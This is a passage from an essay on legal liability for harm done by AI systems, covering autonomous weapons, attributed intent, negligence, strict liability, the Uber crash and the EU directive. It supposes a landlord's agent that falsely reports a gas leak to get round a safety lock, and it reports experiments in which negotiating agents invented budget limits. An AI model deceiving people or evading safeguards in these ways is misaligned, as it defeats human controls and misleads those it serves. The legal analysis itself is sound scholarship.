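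An army can also divide the work so that nobody has the general's knowledge. If ten officers each order 100 engagements, each has only about a 39% chance of causing a wrongful strike, although the army should still expect five wrongful strikes in total. The errors may also be correlated. Suppose the weapon fails only in fog, so that it makes no mistakes in nine campaigns out of ten and fifty in the tenth. The average is still five per campaign, but the chance of at least one wrongful strike falls to 10%, and the general can truthfully say that she expected none.

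Recklessness suits her case better, because the court would ask what risk she knowingly took and whether she had a good enough reason. Accepting five wrongly shot civilians may be justified if soldiers doing the same job would have wrongly shot twenty, but it probably isn't if a slower setting would have cut the errors to one. Bo points out, however, that states have not agreed what error rate is tolerable, and that there are few statistics on human errors for comparison.

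Real systems may be much less accurate than the one in this example. Scharf and Bazzy report that the Israeli army widely used Lavender once it identified targets correctly 90% of the time. At that rate, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 wrong ones, though not every name leads to a strike.

### Commanders and accessories

A commander can be guilty of a war crime without intending one. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers a military commander who knew, or "should have known", that forces under their control were committing or about to commit crimes, and who failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. Zamani traces the idea to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom an American military tribunal held responsible for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so the rule looks promising for cases where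 nobody intended harm.

But Human Rights Watch's objection still applies, because a robot without intentions commits no crime for its commander to prevent. Zamani adds that commanders often lack the technical knowledge to foresee what an autonomous system will do, so it is hard to say what they should have known.

Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), accepts that commanders have little control over weapons that act independently. But he argues that a commander who deploys one with serious and foreseeable targeting defects can be liable. Scharf and Bazzy go further and would treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander would have to make sure that they were properly designed and tested, monitor them, and investigate when they went wrong. Developers and procurement officers could count as commanders too.

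This would give commanders a strong reason to ask how a weapon performed in tests. But a court that convicted a commander on this basis would be punishing him for his own carelessness. If states want to make such carelessness a crime, it would be fairer to say so in a statute.

Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating the people behind a system as accessories, citing the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 over an attack on the village of Bogoro. The judges found that he had knowingly contributed to a group that carried out the crimes, though he had not carried them out himself. They argue that someone who knowingly deployed a risky AI system could likewise be an accessory to a "digital co-perpetrator". The comparison is weak because Katanga knew that his fighters meant to kill villagers, whereas a targeting system that mistakes a bus for a tank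 has no criminal purpose for anyone to know about.

### Treating an AI system's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay start from the fact that courts often find intent without knowing what was in anyone's mind. A man who signs a contract to sell his farm as a joke may have to sell it if the buyer reasonably took him seriously. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, by relying on what their employees knew. Gervais and Nay suggest that a court could likewise treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, then attribute it to the people or firms behind the system. They propose weighing five factors:

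- how far the system acted on its own initiative
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- how risky the setting was and how vulnerable the people in it were

They ran two experiments to test some of this. In the first, an AI agent had to build a small web server while files went missing and settings broke. Over 50 trials, it changed its methods but never replaced its goal, even when it gave up. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated software licences 100 times, and some invented budget limits that nobody had given them. A firm that knows of such results can hardly claim surprise if its own agent lies to a customer.

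Suppose a safety lock prevents the landlord's AI agent from turning off the boiler, so the agent reports a false gas leak to get round the lock. A court using these factors could treat the shutdown as deliberate and attribute it to the landlord or the developer. Neither could then avoid responsibility by arguing that the software acted alone.

One objection to attributing intent to AI systems is that it makes them legal persons under another name. Gervais and Nay reply convincingly that attribution gives a system no rights and leaves responsibility with humans and their firms. Another objection is that the law can make owners pay for what a dangerous dog does without attributing intent to the animal. They answer that people choose an AI system's objectives, whereas nobody designs a dog. This is true, but it suggests that courts should look at what those people chose, in which case the system's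 own "intent" may add little. The legal scholars Ayres and Balkin would drop it and use objective standards of behaviour instead.

The biggest weakness is that pursuing a goal persistently is different from intending the harm that results. The heating agent persistently tried to cut a bill, and the tenant's illness was a side effect. Even if a court treats the shutdown as intentional, it still has to decide whether anyone intended or foresaw the illness. The factor about explaining behaviour is also odd, because a system's obscurity is not evidence of its purpose. Obscurity is a better reason to make the firm produce its records.

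Gervais and Nay are more cautious about criminal liability. They reject the idea that a machine can be guilty and would ask whether a developer or deployer was reckless in releasing a system they knew posed a serious risk. A firm that deliberately avoided testing could not plead ignorance, because courts may treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

### Deliberate misuse and careless use

Intent tests work best against people who use a machine to do something they already wanted to do. A militia leader who sets a munition to strike anyone leaving a particular mosque has directed an attack against civilians, and he is as responsible as if he had used a rifle. His guilt may even be easier to prove than a minelayer's, because the target profile can record what he set the munition to attack.

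A person can also be guilty because of what they knew. Scharf and Bazzy describe an Israeli strike on Biari, a Hamas commander whom an AI system helped locate from intercepted calls. Officers approved the strike despite their colleagues' warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and it killed more than 125 civilians. A court would have to decide whether that harm was clearly excessive, but the officers could not blame the AI system for a risk they had been warned about.

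Prosecutors have a much weaker case against an engineer who skipped the fog tests, or an officer who trusted the screen. Neither wanted to hurt anyone, and they may never have thought of the danger. States partly avoided this problem with mines by punishing an earlier act. Article 9 of the Mine Ban Convention requires members to back the ban with criminal penalties, so a court can convict a soldier just for knowingly laying an anti-personnel mine.

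Gervais and Nay suggest something similar for AI. Their endangerment offences would punish people who knowingly expose others to serious and unjustified danger, even if no harm follows. A company could be guilty if it released a system after its own tests revealed the danger, but not if it ran no tests because nobody there had thought of the danger.

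## Negligence: what care was owed

A company that ran no tests because nobody there thought of the danger may still be negligent, since reasonable engineers might well have run some.

### Duty, breach, causation and damage

A claimant must normally prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her damage. Suppose the landlord with the heating agent also employs a caretaker, who is supposed to read the agent's log every morning. The tenant who fell ill could sue the developer, the landlord as deployer, or the caretaker as operator.

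All three may owe her a duty. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had found a decomposed snail in her ginger beer, and the House of Lords held that a manufacturer can owe a duty to a customer it has never met. Lord Atkin said that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts that they can foresee are likely to injure their neighbours, meaning anyone their acts closely affect. A developer that sells an agent to run heating systems should have tenants in mind. Its duty is less certain if it sold an assistant for writing emails that the landlord then connected to the boiler.

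Each could breach the duty in a different way. The developer might have released the agent without a minimum temperature. The landlord might have ignored an instruction to set one, and the caretaker might have left the log unread for three days. A court would ask what care was reasonable for someone in each position, so it would not expect the caretaker to know how the developer trained the agent.

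The tenant must then show that she would probably not have fallen ill without the breach. If the log contained only "heating schedule optimised", reading it would not have prevented her illness, so the caretaker's failure to read it was not a cause. When more than one breach caused the harm, a court can divide the damages between those responsible, as the Key Largo jury did.

If the tenant was in Spain that week and did not fall ill, she has no claim, however careless everyone was. Courts are also generally more willing to compensate physical injury than distress or lost money, which makes it harder to recover damages for much of the harm a chatbot can do.

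### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Nobody needs to have foreseen this tenant or the exact way she fell ill. In *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), the Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, held that the damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". Lawyers know the case as *The Wagon Mound*.

In October 1951 the ship's crew carelessly let a large quantity of furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. It drifted to a wharf about 600 feet away where men were welding. Their manager stopped the work, made enquiries, decided it was safe and let them carry on. Two days later molten metal fell on some cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water.

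The oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, and anyone could have foreseen that damage. An English rule from 1921 made a careless person liable for every direct consequence of their carelessness, so the fouling might have been enough to make the ship's operators pay for the fire too. The Privy Council rejected the rule as unjust, and the wharf's owners lost their negligence claim.

Two years later a boy won a case in which the accident was just as surprising. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had gone for tea, leaving an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old went in and knocked a lamp into the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded and burned him badly. Experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. But the House of Lords, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), held the Post Office liable because a reasonable person would have foreseen that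 a child might burn himself on a lamp. Lord Reid said it was no defence that the lamp, "a known source of danger", had behaved unpredictably.

The same reasoning could apply to the robot dog that Matthias imagined. Its maker did not foresee that the dog would learn to gallop, but could have foreseen that a machine moving around a flat might knock over a small child, and could have limited the dog's speed. The surprising reason why the dog ran would matter little to a court.

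Courts sometimes describe the danger more narrowly. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), the England and Wales Court of Appeal considered an accident at a factory that hardened metal in molten salt at 800°C. Someone knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of the salt, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a worker called Doughty. Nobody had known that great heat would make such a cover release water, which turned to steam. A splash was foreseeable and could also have burned him, but the judges held that an eruption was different in kind and overturned the trial judge's award of £150.

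The courts treated burns from an exploding lamp as the same kind of harm as burns from a lamp, but burns from erupting salt as a different kind from burns from splashing salt, and it is hard to see why. The judges' best answer was that everyone knew lamps were dangerous and nobody suspected the cover. Even so, the result can depend on how specifically the harm is described, so the defendant will want a lot of detail and the claimant very little.

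How broadly the kind of harm is described matters more for a general-purpose AI system, which can write, buy things, give advice and operate equipment. If the kind of harm is "injury from something the system did wrong", every developer foresees it and the foreseeability requirement excludes nothing, whereas no developer foresees "hypothermia in an elderly tenant after the agent misread a tariff".

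A sensible way to choose is to ask which danger made the defendant's conduct careless. A developer that lets an agent control household equipment without limits creates a risk that people will go without heat, water or light. The tenant's illness falls within that risk, however odd the agent's reasons were. But suppose the agent answers her complaints by emailing her brother that she has died, and he collapses from shock. A minimum temperature setting would not have protected him, so he would have to show that it was careless to let the agent send messages unchecked. He might succeed, since developers know that these systems produce false statements.

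On this approach, a developer that gives a system more powers must think about more dangers. That seems fair, and it does not make the developer liable for every harm, because the claimant must still show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently.

### The Hand test

Foreseeing a harm does not oblige anyone to prevent it at any cost. Learned Hand, an American federal judge, suggested how to decide what care is enough in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man who looked after it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

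B < P × L

Most precautions make an accident less likely without ruling it out, so the cost of a precaution should be compared with the reduction in expected loss. Suppose an accident with the heating agent would cause $1,000,000 of harm, and a temperature limit costing $12,000 would cut its probability from 3% to 1%. The limit would reduce the expected loss from $30,000 to $10,000, saving $20,000 for $12,000, so a developer that omits it is negligent.

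Suppose the developer could also pay someone $12,000 to watch the agent at night, which would cut the probability of harm from 1% to 0.5%. This would reduce the expected loss by only $5,000, so the developer may do without it.

Under the test, a dollar of harm to a stranger counts as much as a dollar of the developer's own money, which is one of its attractions. But it also allows a company to leave a known danger in place because removing it costs too much, and that is harder to accept when the danger is a death than when it is a broken window.

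The test also needs figures that may not exist. Hand conceded in 1949 that statistics for the probabilities are never available. Suppose one engineer thinks the temperature limit would cut the probability by a tenth of a percentage point, and another thinks ten points. The saving is $1,000 on the lower estimate and $100,000 on the higher. A court could instead ask just whether the cut would exceed 1.2 points, the level at which the limit pays for itself. That question is easier, but these two engineers would still disagree.

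Sometimes the probability of harm hardly matters. The owners of two ships damaged in the Sydney fire brought their own case, *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*. They could argue more freely than the wharf's owners that the fire was foreseeable. If the wharf's owners had proved this, they might also have shown that their own manager was careless to resume welding, which would have defeated their claim. The shipowners' evidence showed that the *Wagon Mound*'s officers would have thought a fire possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances.

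This time the Privy Council found the ship's operators negligent. Nobody had quantified the risk, but stopping the spill would have been easy and saved money, so a reasonable engineer would not have ignored even a small risk. The judges contrasted this with a case in which a cricket ball struck a woman on a quiet road. Balls had reached the road about six times in 28 years, and the House of Lords had held that a reasonable person could disregard such a small risk. The Privy Council explained that disregarding a small risk is acceptable only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it.

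So if a developer could have added a minimum temperature with a few lines of code, a court can find the developer negligent without knowing how likely the harm was. Expensive precautions against rare disasters are much harder to judge. Suppose a failure would cause $10 billion of harm, and estimates of its probability range from one in a million to one in a thousand. The expected loss is then between $10,000 and $10 million, so a $1 million precaution that would prevent the failure could be a waste of money or plainly necessary.

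Such doubt usually helps the defendant, because the claimant has to prove her case. It could also give a developer a reason not to investigate. Courts can respond by treating investigation itself as a precaution. If a $50,000 test would have shown which estimate was more accurate, the developer may have been negligent in not running it.

### What the rest of the industry does

A developer that did not run such a test might be negligent even if none of its competitors ran one. Hand had rejected a defence based on industry practice in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale struck off New Jersey and the barges sank. Other tugs had heard radio forecasts of bad weather and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Most owners did not supply radios at the time. Hand still held the tug owners liable, because a whole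 industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

Common practice is still evidence of what was reasonable. In Doughty's case, it helped the factory that firms in England and the United States had used the same covers for over 20 years without suspecting any danger. But practice is better evidence of what people knew than of what they should have done about it. The tug owners, for example, knew about storms and could have bought radios to receive warnings of them.

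If no developer has ever seen an agent falsely report a gas leak to get round a safety lock, a developer that didn't guard against it can fairly say that nobody else did either. That excuse no longer holds after a few published reports of agents doing this. Developers may still not add a safeguard, because the first to pay for one could lose customers to rivals that don't. If common practice were a complete defence, the industry could set its own legal standard by doing nothing.

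### Judging AI by objective standards

The tests so far concern what people did, and none requires a court to decide what an AI system intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, think the law should generally treat AI this way. They argue that today's AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a rule that requires intent could let the people who use them escape liability. They would use objective standards, which judge conduct against an external measure such as reasonable care.

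Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a senator's crimes and it invents three. Under American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a court looked for this state of mind in the chatbot, the senator would always lose. Ayres and Balkin point out that the rule protects the freedom of people who might otherwise be silenced by fear of lawsuits. They argue that this reason does not apply to a program, which has no such freedom and cannot be frightened into silence.

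Negligence would depend on whether the chatbot's designers took reasonable care in choosing training material, filtering answers, testing the system and updating it. If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third offers it to the public, each company's duty would depend on its part in the work. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes would not excuse a careless design. A user who published the chatbot's list would also have a duty to check it.

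Even if a program cannot fear liability, its developer can, and might stop the chatbot from discussing politicians' misconduct at all, including real scandals. Readers would then lose true information. Ayres and Balkin consider the rights of listeners and reply that courts do not protect a malicious speaker just because people want to hear him. That is true, but it supports giving AI companies the same protection as newspapers, and their proposal gives AI companies less. A newspaper that printed the three false crimes would owe the senator damages only if it had been at least reckless, whereas the AI company would have to pay for carelessness alone. There may be good reasons for this difference, such as the number of people a chatbot can defame in a day, but the program's lack of intentions does not justify it.

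Their proposal is also very broad, applying a reasonableness standard to AI wherever the law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human. Taken literally, this could make an officer a war criminal for carelessly trusting a targeting screen, even though an officer who carelessly misread a shape through binoculars would not be convicted. Ayres and Balkin work out their idea only for defamation and copyright, and it is much more convincing for civil claims than for criminal trials.

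Ayres and Balkin's best point is that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a person with software. An employer is generally liable for the carelessness at work of an employee, even one the employer chose and supervised well. If a caretaker had turned off the boiler in January, the landlord would probably have to pay. If a court judged the agent's act in the same way, the landlord would have to pay however carefully he had chosen the agent, but he might not if the court considered only his own care. Ayres and Balkin use both approaches, and the tenant's claim could depend on which one a court adopted.

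### California's AB 316

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law passed as AB 316, and LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), knew of no defendant who had used this excuse successfully. It gave the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a man that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

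Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would also keep out relevant evidence about how an accident happened. The final text allows defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Although a developer cannot argue that its agent acted alone, it can still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the agent did. The two arguments may sound much the same in practice. If California's courts follow the approach in the Edinburgh lamp case, the foreseeability argument will fail whenever the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the agent's behaviour was not.

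The law does not make negligence easier to prove. A claimant must still establish every element, as the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged. The law also does not settle how a developer, a deployer and an operator should share the blame, so each can still argue that the others are at fault.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

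The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software alternately classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it failed to predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, so it relied on Vasquez to respond. She had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before the impact. Her phone records showed she was streaming a television show, although her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on another phone.

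The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also found that Uber had contributed. The company had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and rarely checked its recordings of operators at work. Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed.

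These findings would give a claimant a good case that Uber was negligent. Uber had already used two operators, so it knew the precaution was practical and what it cost. The Volvo already had its own braking system. Uber might have replied that two braking systems could interfere with each other, and Fortune (2019) reports that Volvo's was off to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". No court decided whether this was reasonable, because Uber settled with Herzberg's family. If the family had sued, federal law would have barred them from using the NTSB's report as evidence.

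Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Polk (2019), the prosecutor who reviewed Uber's conduct, concluded without giving reasons, in a one-page letter, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. The prosecutor in her case told the judge that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that, with only one employee in the car, an accident had been a matter of time.

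Even before the charge, Elish (2019) used the crash in *Moral Crumple Zones* to illustrate how blame falls on the nearest human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish, who researches how people work with automated systems, argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation.

Part of her explanation is what engineers call the handoff problem. When automation does nearly all the work, people pay less attention and lose practice, so they are bad at taking over in an emergency. Yet designers and regulators often rely on them to do that. The operator is also easy to see. Television stations repeatedly showed the video of Vasquez looking down, but there was no comparable footage of the decision to remove the second operator. When people speak of "human error", they usually mean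 the operator's error, not the designer's.

Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see that anything had gone wrong, and the news reports came only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. People are more likely to blame an operator when the accident is sudden and public and it looks as if she could have stopped it.

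Elish's account concerns public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and it does not clear Vasquez, who had several seconds to act. But Uber should have expected operators to lose concentration on a dull route they had driven many times. A company that relies on a person to catch its system's mistakes should design the job so that an ordinary person can do it. Elish reports that Google changed the direction of its self-driving car programme after deciding it could not reasonably solve the handoff problem, which suggests that Uber could have known about the danger too.

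### Harm that remains after reasonable care

Negligence law could in principle have held both Uber and Vasquez liable, because both were arguably careless. It helps a victim much less when everyone was careful. In the heating example, a developer that pays for the temperature limit has met the Hand test, but a 1% chance of an accident remains. If 100 developers in the same position all install the limit, about one accident will probably still happen. The person injured suffers $1,000,000 of harm and cannot recover it from a developer that took reasonable care, even though all 100 profited from selling their agents.

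Doughty was in much the same position. Lord Pearce expressed great sympathy for a man injured "through no fault of his own" but ruled against him. Another judge, Lord Justice Harman, thought it might well be desirable to make employers insure their workers against such accidents, but the law of negligence did not require it. The factory had taken reasonable care, so it did not have to compensate Doughty for his burns.

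## Strict liability: paying without fault

Under strict liability, Doughty would not have lost just because the factory had been careful. But courts apply strict liability only to certain kinds of case, and the injured person still has something to prove in each. The kinds that matter most for AI are abnormally dangerous activities, defective products and wrongs committed by employees.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

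John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. In December 1860 the water burst through old mine shafts underneath and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine nearby. The contractors had found the shafts and not sealed them properly, but Rylands himself had not been careless. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords made him pay anyway. A landowner bears the risk when he puts land to an unusual use by collecting something there that is likely to do damage if it escapes.

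English judges have since narrowed the rule. In 1942 Norah Read was inspecting shells in a munitions factory when one exploded and injured her. She lost in *Read v J Lyons & Co* (1946) because nothing had escaped from the factory. Later judges limited the rule to foreseeable kinds of damage and excluded personal injury, so the tenant who fell ill when the heating agent turned off her boiler could not recover under it.

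American courts do apply a rule of this kind to injuries. The second edition of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts* lists six factors that suggest an activity is abnormally dangerous:

- it carries a high risk of some harm
- the harm is likely to be serious
- reasonable care cannot remove the risk
- few people do it
- the place is unsuitable for it
- its dangers outweigh its value to the community

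The third edition reduces these to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Blasting with explosives is the usual example. A minefield would probably qualify too, although separate rules govern what states must pay for war damage.

The claimant must also show that the activity harmed her, and that the harm was of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v Preston Mill Co.* (1954), blasting more than two miles from a mink farm frightened the mother mink, and they killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because people consider blasting dangerous for its flying rock and shock waves, not because it might frighten mink.

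Most uses of AI would fail the test because they are too common. Testing whether an agent can shut down a power grid is a better candidate, since few companies do this and a mistake could cut off a hospital. But a company sued over such a mistake might cite *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), about a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner held that negligence was the right standard because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak. A court might also apply negligence to the company if better containment would have stopped the agent from reaching the real grid. The claimant would answer that nobody yet knows how to make such agents reliably safe, so a serious risk remains even with the best containment available.

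### Defective products

William Greenman was using a power tool that his wife had given him when a piece of wood flew out of it and struck his forehead. In *Greenman v Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable when a defect in its product injures someone. The claimant must prove that the defect caused the injury and, normally, that the product was already defective when it left the manufacturer.

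*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) divides American product claims into three kinds. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The bottler must pay for any resulting injury even if its inspections were excellent. A *design defect* affects every unit, and a *warning defect* is a failure to give adequate instructions. Gabison and Xian note that courts may decide design cases by considering what alternative designs existed, which resembles a negligence inquiry.

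This matters for AI because every copy of a software version is normally identical. The agent that turned off the tenant's boiler ran the same program as all the others, so she could not claim that hers was a faulty copy, like a cracked bottle. She would have to argue that the design was defective, perhaps because it lacked a minimum temperature, and she would need much the same evidence as in a negligence claim. But the court would judge the product rather than the people who made it, so she would not have to find out which engineer knew what.

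She may also have to show that the agent is a product, because courts usually judge harm caused by a service, such as legal advice, under negligence rather than strict liability. Gabison and Xian think that software has features of both, and that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. If courts followed this reasoning, developers would have a strange incentive to make their agents more autonomous, since strict liability would then be less likely to apply.

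### Employers and AI agents

An employer's liability for an employee is strict in a narrower sense, because the claimant must still show that the employee did something wrong in the course of the job. If a delivery driver borrows the van to take his brother to a wedding and hits a cyclist, his employer probably doesn't have to pay.

Some lawyers would extend this rule to AI agents, so that whoever sets one to work is liable for its mistakes. A 2025 bill in the Rhode Island Senate would similarly make developers strictly liable when an advanced AI model injures someone other than its user through conduct that would be negligent or intentional in a human.

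Gabison and Xian point out that legal agency requires both sides to agree, and that today's AI agents cannot really agree to anything. This objection seems weak. The consent requirement protects the worker, and it's hard to see why an AI's inability to consent should shield the landlord from liability to the tenant.

Control is a bigger difficulty. People who hire an independent contractor are not usually liable for the contractor's carelessness, and courts look at the contract and at who controlled the work to decide whether someone was a contractor or an employee. The landlord chose the goal, but the developer trained the agent, updates it and decides what it can refuse to do. The landlord therefore looks more like a heating firm's customer than an employer. Gabison and Xian add that he could still be liable for choosing the agent carelessly or failing to supervise it, though the tenant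 would then have to prove negligence.

Someone must also decide when an agent has done wrong. Ayres and Balkin suggest that a court could compare what the agent did with what a careful person would have done. Suppose the agent looks after 10,000 flats for a year and makes one mistake, turning off an elderly woman's heating in January. Human caretakers would have made five mistakes, so the agent's record is better than a careful caretaker's. But a court that considered only that act would find the agent careless, because no careful caretaker would have done it. Employers already pay for a single lapse by an excellent employee, which suggests that the court should judge the act rather than the record.

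### Shavell's argument about levels of activity

The risk of an accident depends on how often people do something as well as how carefully they do it. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell showed that the two rules treat frequency differently.

Suppose a company is considering putting its agent in another block of flats. Even with due care, the expected harm to residents is $10,000. The company would earn $6,000 after paying for that care.

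Under negligence, the company owes nothing if it takes due care, so it goes ahead and keeps its $6,000. The residents bear $10,000 of expected harm, so society loses $4,000. Under strict liability, the company would expect to pay the $10,000 itself and lose $4,000, so it leaves the block alone.

If the deployment would earn $15,000 instead, the company goes ahead under either rule, and society gains $5,000. The rules then differ only in who bears the harm. Strict liability therefore stops only deployments that do more harm than good, at least if the company's earnings reflect all the benefits and a court can measure all the harm.

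In theory, a court could call the $6,000 deployment negligent because it was not worth doing. Shavell argues that courts seldom try to judge whether an activity was worth doing. A judge can tell whether a driver was speeding but has little idea whether the journey was worth making. The cheap munitions raised the same problem, because each strike might have passed a test of reasonable care even though frequent use increased the total harm.

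Shavell also argued that when victims can reduce accidents by changing how much they do, strict liability may weaken their reason to do so, because somebody else will pay. A man who lets an experimental agent run his workshop could use it less. Johna Story was not using Tesla's software, so she could not have reduced her risk that way. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger for harm to bystanders than for harm to users.

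### The EU Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, the European Union will apply strict liability expressly to software. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive covers AI systems, according to the *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* from the law firm Wolf Theiss. The Austrian draft law expressly treats software as a product whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone developed or supplied it commercially.

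A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts may consider whether the product keeps learning after sale, so the manufacturer of Matthias's robot dog would not avoid liability merely because the dog taught itself to gallop. They will also consider how long the manufacturer kept control of the product. A company that can still update its software may have to pay for harm caused by a bad update or by its failure to supply a necessary security update.

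The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive gives her several ways to do so. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court must then presume that the product was defective if the company

- fails to disclose the evidence
- has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- sold a product that obviously malfunctioned in normal use

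If a claimant proves a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes it once she shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

This could decide the tenant's case. She cannot read the agent's program, and an expert might need months to explain why it turned off the boiler. But turning off the heating in midwinter looks like an obvious malfunction, and illness is a typical result of a cold flat. The developer would then have to show that the agent was safe or that something else made her ill.

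The directive covers death and physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used only for work, and the loss of private data. Covington (2025), an American law firm, expects more claims as a result. However, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a firm selling an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money. If the agent had emptied the tenant's savings account instead of turning off her heating, she would have to rely on other law.

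She also could not use the directive against the landlord, because he only used the agent. He would count as a manufacturer if he substantially modified the agent and then put it into service. If the developer is outside the EU, she can usually claim against its importer or its representative in the EU. Contract terms cannot exclude this liability in advance.

Manufacturers keep one important defence. They do not have to pay if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This is harder to satisfy than the negligence test, because a company cannot rely on what other companies knew or normally did. Even so, the defence would probably have protected the maker of the cover that burned Doughty, and developers will surely use it when a model does something nobody has seen before. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026),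 a survey by another law firm, notes that states may depart from the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

Several countries will miss the deadline, though at least five have written the directive into national law. Reed Smith found over the summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and Wolf Theiss has since added Slovakia. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. In late November Wolf Theiss still listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as unfinished, and on 4 December Januschewsky found no government bill in the Austrian parliament. In the summer Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

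Delay matters because a directive does not normally bind private companies until a state has turned it into national law. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively to products sold after 8 December, but people in other late countries may have to wait for the new rules. Even in countries that have passed the new law, the old rules still govern products that reached the market before 9 December.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

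The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, and withdrew it in 2025. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused what the system did. The directive would have helped in some cases that the product directive does not cover, such as the tenant's claim against the landlord.

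The European Parliament argued about the withdrawal in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on AI. That answers the complaint that AI is unregulated, but the Act provides for duties and fines and gives an injured person no claim to compensation.

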